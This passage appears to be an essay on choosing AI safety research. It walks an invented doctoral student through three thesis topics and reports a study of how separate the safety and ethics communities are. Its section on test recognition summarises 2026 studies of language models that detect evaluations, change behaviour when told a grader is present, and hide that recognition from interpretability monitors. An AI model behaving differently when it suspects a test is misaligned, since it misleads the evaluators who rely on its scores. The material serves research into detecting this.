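Even perfect measurement wouldn't settle which harms matter most. Suppose a student finds a fault in hiring software that has been rejecting thousands of qualified applicants because of their race, and the company fixes it. She may have done more to reduce harm to people alive now than most safety researchers do in a career, but almost nothing to reduce existential risk, unless her work also helps the governance of AI in the way Critch hopes.

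Many researchers in AI ethics reject existential risk as the measure of impact. Roytburg and Miller, citing Timnit Gebru among others, summarise their case as a *distraction argument*. These researchers argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that concentrating on unlikely future catastrophes diverts them from harms AI is already causing, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Those communities must then wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Ethics researchers also tend to see harm as the product of institutions and unequal histories, so they ask whose values a system serves before asking whether it follows them.

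The usual reply starts from the size of the possible loss. If research lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation out of 8 billion, without counting future generations. A critic can answer that nobody could verify such a reduction, whereas an auditor can count the rejected applicants. This seriously weakens the existential standard as a way of judging past work, because nobody can disprove a researcher's claim to have made a tiny reduction. But it doesn't make the danger smaller, and a standard that counted only measurable harms would ignore every catastrophe until it happened.

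The charge of distraction also needs evidence that one kind of work takes resources from the other. Some projects help both, since a method that reveals why a model rejected an applicant may also help reveal a hidden goal. Roytburg and Miller add the engineering complaint that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to guide changes to a model. This criticism is fair for some recommendations, but "reduce existential risk" is no more specific.

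Other standards fall in between. In their survey, for example, O'Brien and colleagues counted disasters far smaller than extinction as severe harm, though their threshold would probably exclude the fault in the hiring software.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 relevant papers, of which they classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set.

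They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen partners from the two fields at random, the figure would have been about 50%. But the percentages for each field (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) produce 83.1% overall only if the calculation leaves out collaborations with authors whose work touches on both fields. The pure specialists do collaborate mostly within their own field, but 51% of the regular authors in the network have published work that touches on both.

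Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The top 5% lay on 88.1%, though the abstract describes this result as 5% of papers accounting for over 85% of the links. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this concentration arises because co-author networks depend on a few prolific people, whatever their subject. There is slightly clearer evidence that the fields are distant from each other, since chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

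The nearly equal numbers of papers suggest that neither field has crowded the other out of these conferences, but they don't measure money or political attention, so the study can't show whether safety research takes resources from ethics. Co-authors tend to share a department, so the division between the fields may come as much from where people work as from what they value. Whatever the cause, a specialist in either field will probably get most of her advice from people who share her standard, and is less likely to hear the best case against it.

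## One doctoral student's choice worked through

This example follows an invented student in the first year of a computer science doctorate. She programs well, likes mathematics and wants to make a catastrophe from AI less likely. Her supervisor studies image classifiers and would like her thesis to be about keeping them accurate when conditions change. She is more interested in whether language models behave differently when they recognise a test, and in a mathematical theory of agents. Her supervisor would allow either topic but knows little about them. A colleague in the department who works on language models could co-supervise, but nobody there works on the theory of agents.

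### Image classifiers in changed conditions

A classifier that does well on clear photographs can do badly on the same photographs with noise or blur added. According to earlier work reviewed in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), training it on one kind of damage doesn't protect it against other kinds, but starting from a model trained on a very large dataset helps substantially. The problem also affects newer systems that handle both images and text. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that their robustness didn't simply follow from their size. Other work tries to predict when classifiers will fail. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests this on 15 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity, and on photographs collected independently under controlled conditions.

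Her theory of change might begin with her finding a way for a classifier to detect when an image is too unlike its training data. Other researchers would adapt the method to the general-purpose systems that could cause a catastrophe, a company would install it, and the system would refer a case to a person when it would otherwise have made a confident mistake. The weakest step is the adaptation, because a method for blurred photographs may have no counterpart in a system that writes code. The thesis would therefore be valuable mainly for instrumental reasons. Someone who runs careful experiments well would teach her to do the same, and safety research needs people who can tell whether a method still works on unfamiliar data.

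### Language models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from tests (413) or real use (333). Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. But the models were asked directly, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models notice tests unprompted and act on it.

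The evidence about behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models and varied the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both statements reduced average compliance, and mentioning a grader didn't reduce it more than saying the situation was real. The effects varied widely between models, and one framing reduced compliance by 44 percentage points in one model. Telling a model about a grader also isn't the same as letting it work out for itself that it is being tested.

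Researchers can't easily see when a model has worked out that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that six open models represented tests and real use differently in their activations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was in a test. In commercial models too, a model's silence about being tested is becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, while unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to signal its recognition of tests in a way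 they could check, but none of the three families of interpretability methods they tried reliably detected that recognition.

In this thesis, the student would develop a way to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator would use it before a release and discover that a good safety score was misleading, and the company would fix the model or hold it back. There is some demand for this. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic's alignment researchers would like others to study what models know about their situation and how this affects their behaviour. The measurement is the weakest step, because making a prompt look less like a test changes its wording in other ways, and any of those changes could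 alter the model's behaviour. If she solved this, the thesis would have direct value. A partial result could still have instrumental value as evidence that evaluators shouldn't rely on certain scores.

### A mathematical theory of agents

Theorists often study ideal agents because real ones are too complicated. The Solomonoff inductor, for example, predicts by considering every computer program that could have produced its observations and giving more weight to shorter programs, which no computer could do. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models, so that proofs about alignment would apply to real systems.

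One of its questions would suit this thesis: is there a language for describing possible environments that lets an agent calculate both its best plan and its *regret* in a practical amount of time? Regret is how much worse the agent does than it would have if it had known its environment from the start. UK AISI lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work, though it mentions two candidate languages that Kosoy proposed. The lack of earlier work makes the question neglected, but also makes it hard for the student to estimate how long an answer would take.

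Suppose she proves that agents of a certain kind keep pursuing the goal they were given in situations they have never encountered. The thesis would have direct value if other theorists extended the proof to systems more like those companies build, developers chose designs the proof covers, and those designs stayed safe in circumstances nobody could test. The extension is the weakest step, because a large trained network may violate an assumption the proof needs. All three steps would probably take longer than her doctorate. Until then, the thesis would have instrumental value, since she would get good at finding hidden assumptions in other people's safety arguments and other theorists could build on her definitions.

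### What the five views would advise

None of the people below has considered this student, so their advice has to be inferred from what they have written.

- Scoring areas: Critch's scores for helpfulness count against image classifiers, and his high educational score for agent foundations favours the theory if she mainly wants to learn. He didn't score test recognition, though his reasons for valuing interpretability apply to some of it.
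- Working backwards from a goal: the Google DeepMind team would choose test recognition, which it already uses as an example of a goal with a proxy task. It would expect her to know within about two weeks whether her first approach was promising.
- Starting from the deepest questions: Ngo and Soares would probably prefer the theory, as long as it helped explain why good behaviour should survive a large increase in ability. Ngo would be warier of test recognition if it ended in a memo for politicians.
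- Avoiding harm: Hendrycks would ask whether each method improves safety by more than general capability. Dai would rather she showed company leaders that their tests can mislead them than solved a problem they could already see.
- Building skill first: Gleave would look at the supervision before the topic, which favours image classifiers unless the co-supervisor is good and has time for her.

Nobody on this list would choose image classifiers for the results alone, so if she takes that topic, she should say she is doing it for the training. They disagree most about the theory, and test recognition is a reasonable first or second choice for nearly all of them. They would all want her to state her reasons, since each view depends on a claim that could be wrong.

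She may be able to use her supervisor's expertise without taking the supervisor's topic. Anthropic's researchers warn that monitors that read a model's activations may fail when the data changes, for instance if developers train a monitor on invented examples and then use it on the model's own output. Her supervisor studies the same problem in a different kind of model. One chapter of a thesis on test recognition could ask whether a detector built with one kind of test works on another. The supervisor could judge the experiments, and the co-supervisor could check whether they make sense for language models.

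### Adding the time left

Before choosing any of the three, she should check that a doctorate makes sense. The break-even formula gives an answer for one date, but she doesn't know the date, so she considers three possible dates. All the figures in this calculation are invented. If she starts work now without a doctorate, she produces one unit of useful research a year. If she trains first, she produces half a unit a year for four years and three units a year after that.

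| Useful period ends after | Probability | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 years | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 15 | 35 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 14.0 |

Training does better on average but worse in the two-year case. Work done in that case might be worth more per unit, but it would have to be worth about 23 times as much to reverse the result. If she trains, she does one unit less work in that case, which is an expected loss of 0.3 units. Her expected gain from the other two cases is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.8 units, about 23 times the loss.

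She should be most doubtful of the estimate of three units a year. If a doctorate raised her output to only 1.5 units a year, training would average 7.9 units, hardly more than the 7.5 from starting now, and work in the two-year case would have to be worth only 2.2 times as much to reverse the result. She would do better to spend a week asking the supervisor's former students what they learned than refining her forecast of when AGI will arrive.

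She can use the same figures to compare topics. The 14.0 assumes that her thesis produces useful safety research at half the normal rate, as one on test recognition might. If a thesis on image classifiers produced none, the average would fall to 12.3. The supervisor's better training would make up for this if it raised her later output from 3 units a year to about 3.4. If the theory thesis produced results at half the normal rate, but they were usable only if there were fifteen years, the average would be 12.9. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about her later output, so the case for test recognition depends on her getting supervision nearly as good as she would for image classifiers.

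### Eight questions about a proposal

She now has a preferred topic but no project. George Heilmeier, who directed the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for assessing a research proposal, and the agency still uses them. The table paraphrases the questions from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* and gives answers she might write for a project on test recognition. The cost and time in the answers are invented.

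| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Find out how much worse an AI system behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | They count a model's remarks about being tested, or ask it afterwards. It may recognise a test without remarking on it, and a later answer doesn't show what it recognised at the time. |
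| What is new, and why should it work? | Give the model the same task with and without one cue that suggests a test. Image researchers already change one feature of a picture at a time. |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Evaluators would know which good scores to distrust before a company released a model. |
| What are the risks? | The cue may affect behaviour for some other reason. A published list of cues could also end up in training data and help later models spot tests. |
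| What will it cost? | $3,000 for running models. |
| How long will it take? | Six months for a first paper. |
| What are the halfway and final exams? | Halfway, the method finds the known difference in a model trained to act differently in tests. At the end, it predicts behaviour in real use better than the ordinary test score does. |

The questions also show weaknesses in the other topics. For image classifiers, she could easily name a hospital or carmaker that would care about the result, but would struggle to name anyone who would use it to prevent a catastrophe. For the theory, an expert can check whether the proof is correct, but no obvious exam would show that it applies to a trained network. Ngo might reply that some of the best theoretical work in history would have failed a questionnaire like this. The student can allow for that by accepting a smaller exam, such as proving the result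 for an environment with only two states.

Answering all eight questions takes an afternoon, and the supervisor and co-supervisor can then disagree with particular answers. They are most likely to object to the third answer, because it is hard to change one cue in a paragraph without also changing the request.

### Which step to try first

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, used to begin projects with the easy parts, then find that the hard part couldn't be done and have to throw away the rest. He now recommends starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time spent on it. After he changed his methods, he went from over a year of little progress to finishing a project about every four months, though he says other changes also contributed.

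Suppose the student's project requires two steps to succeed. She has to find pairs of prompts that people consider the same request but that a model rates very differently when asked whether they come from a test. This takes a week and has a 50% chance of success. She also has to write the software to run and score the tasks on several models, which takes four weeks and has a 90% chance of success. If she starts with the prompts, she spends one week and then, half the time, four more, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks. If she starts with the software, she spends an average of 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but if she kept trying projects with these odds until one worked, she would need an average of about 6.7 weeks in the first order and 10.9 in the second.

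When a step has a chance *p* of success and takes time *t*, and she learns the result only at the end, she should start with the step that has the highest (1 − *p*)/*t*. This is 0.5 a week for the prompts and 0.025 for the software. Steinhardt prefers −ln(*p*)/*t*, which assumes that a failure can show up at any point during a step. The two formulas can give different orders when steps have similar scores. In one of his examples, a half-hour task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. The first formula puts the short task first, while the second puts the long one first by a narrow margin. Since nobody knows such probabilities precisely, either order is fine here.

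When the riskiest step seems to depend on finishing the others, she can try a rough version of it first. For example, she can test ten pairs of prompts by hand, without writing software. She can also replace subtle cues with an outright statement that the model is in a test or in real use. If its behaviour doesn't change, subtle cues are less likely to change it, although the model might not treat her statement as true.

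Nayan and colleagues have already run a version of this experiment and found an average gap of one percentage point between the grader framing and the real-situation framing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 17,000 independent answers to each version, nearly as many as they scored across all 35 models and all the framings. For a ten-point gap, she would need about 220 per version. She should therefore look first for a model and a kind of task with a large gap. She can work this out with a few hours' arithmetic before running anything.

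There are quick tests for the other topics too. For image classifiers, she could take a model trained on a very large dataset and test it on her damaged images. If it classifies nearly all of them correctly, a new method has little left to improve. For the theory, she could spend a few days looking for a counterexample to the result she hopes to prove, or work out the smallest case by hand. If she found a counterexample, she would know to add an assumption or try another result before spending a year on the proof.

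### Signs that she should change topic

One failed experiment is a poor reason to leave, because it rules out only one way of carrying out an idea. Steinhardt advises asking why it failed. If the first pairs of prompts don't work because the wording was clumsy, she can write better ones. If every cue she removes also changes what the request means, all similar designs will fail for the same reason, and she needs a different approach to the problem or a different problem. A rejected paper is also weak evidence, given how often reviewers disagree.

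It is a more serious problem if the people she named as users don't want the result. Suppose she shows a draft to three evaluators and each says that it wouldn't change any decision, even if it were correct. Her theory of change is then missing a step. She can look for another user, but if she can't find one within a few months, she should stop claiming direct relevance and ask whether she would choose the project for its training alone.

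Other people may also answer her question first. The four papers on test recognition described above all appeared in 2026, so she should check every few months whether her question is still open. If another group is about to answer it, her work may only let people use the answer a few weeks sooner. The same applies if AI agents could soon do the rest of her work. In either case, she could move to a neighbouring question and still use most of what she has learned.

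Changes in her own reasons are harder to notice. If she finds a new reason each time the last one fails, she is probably defending a choice she would no longer make. To check for this, she can compare her current reasons with the theory of change she wrote at the start.

If she sees one of these signs, she should compare what she could still achieve on each topic and ignore the time she has already spent. In her first year, switching may well be the better choice. With six months left, she should usually finish the thesis and then choose a better problem, unless finishing it would do harm.
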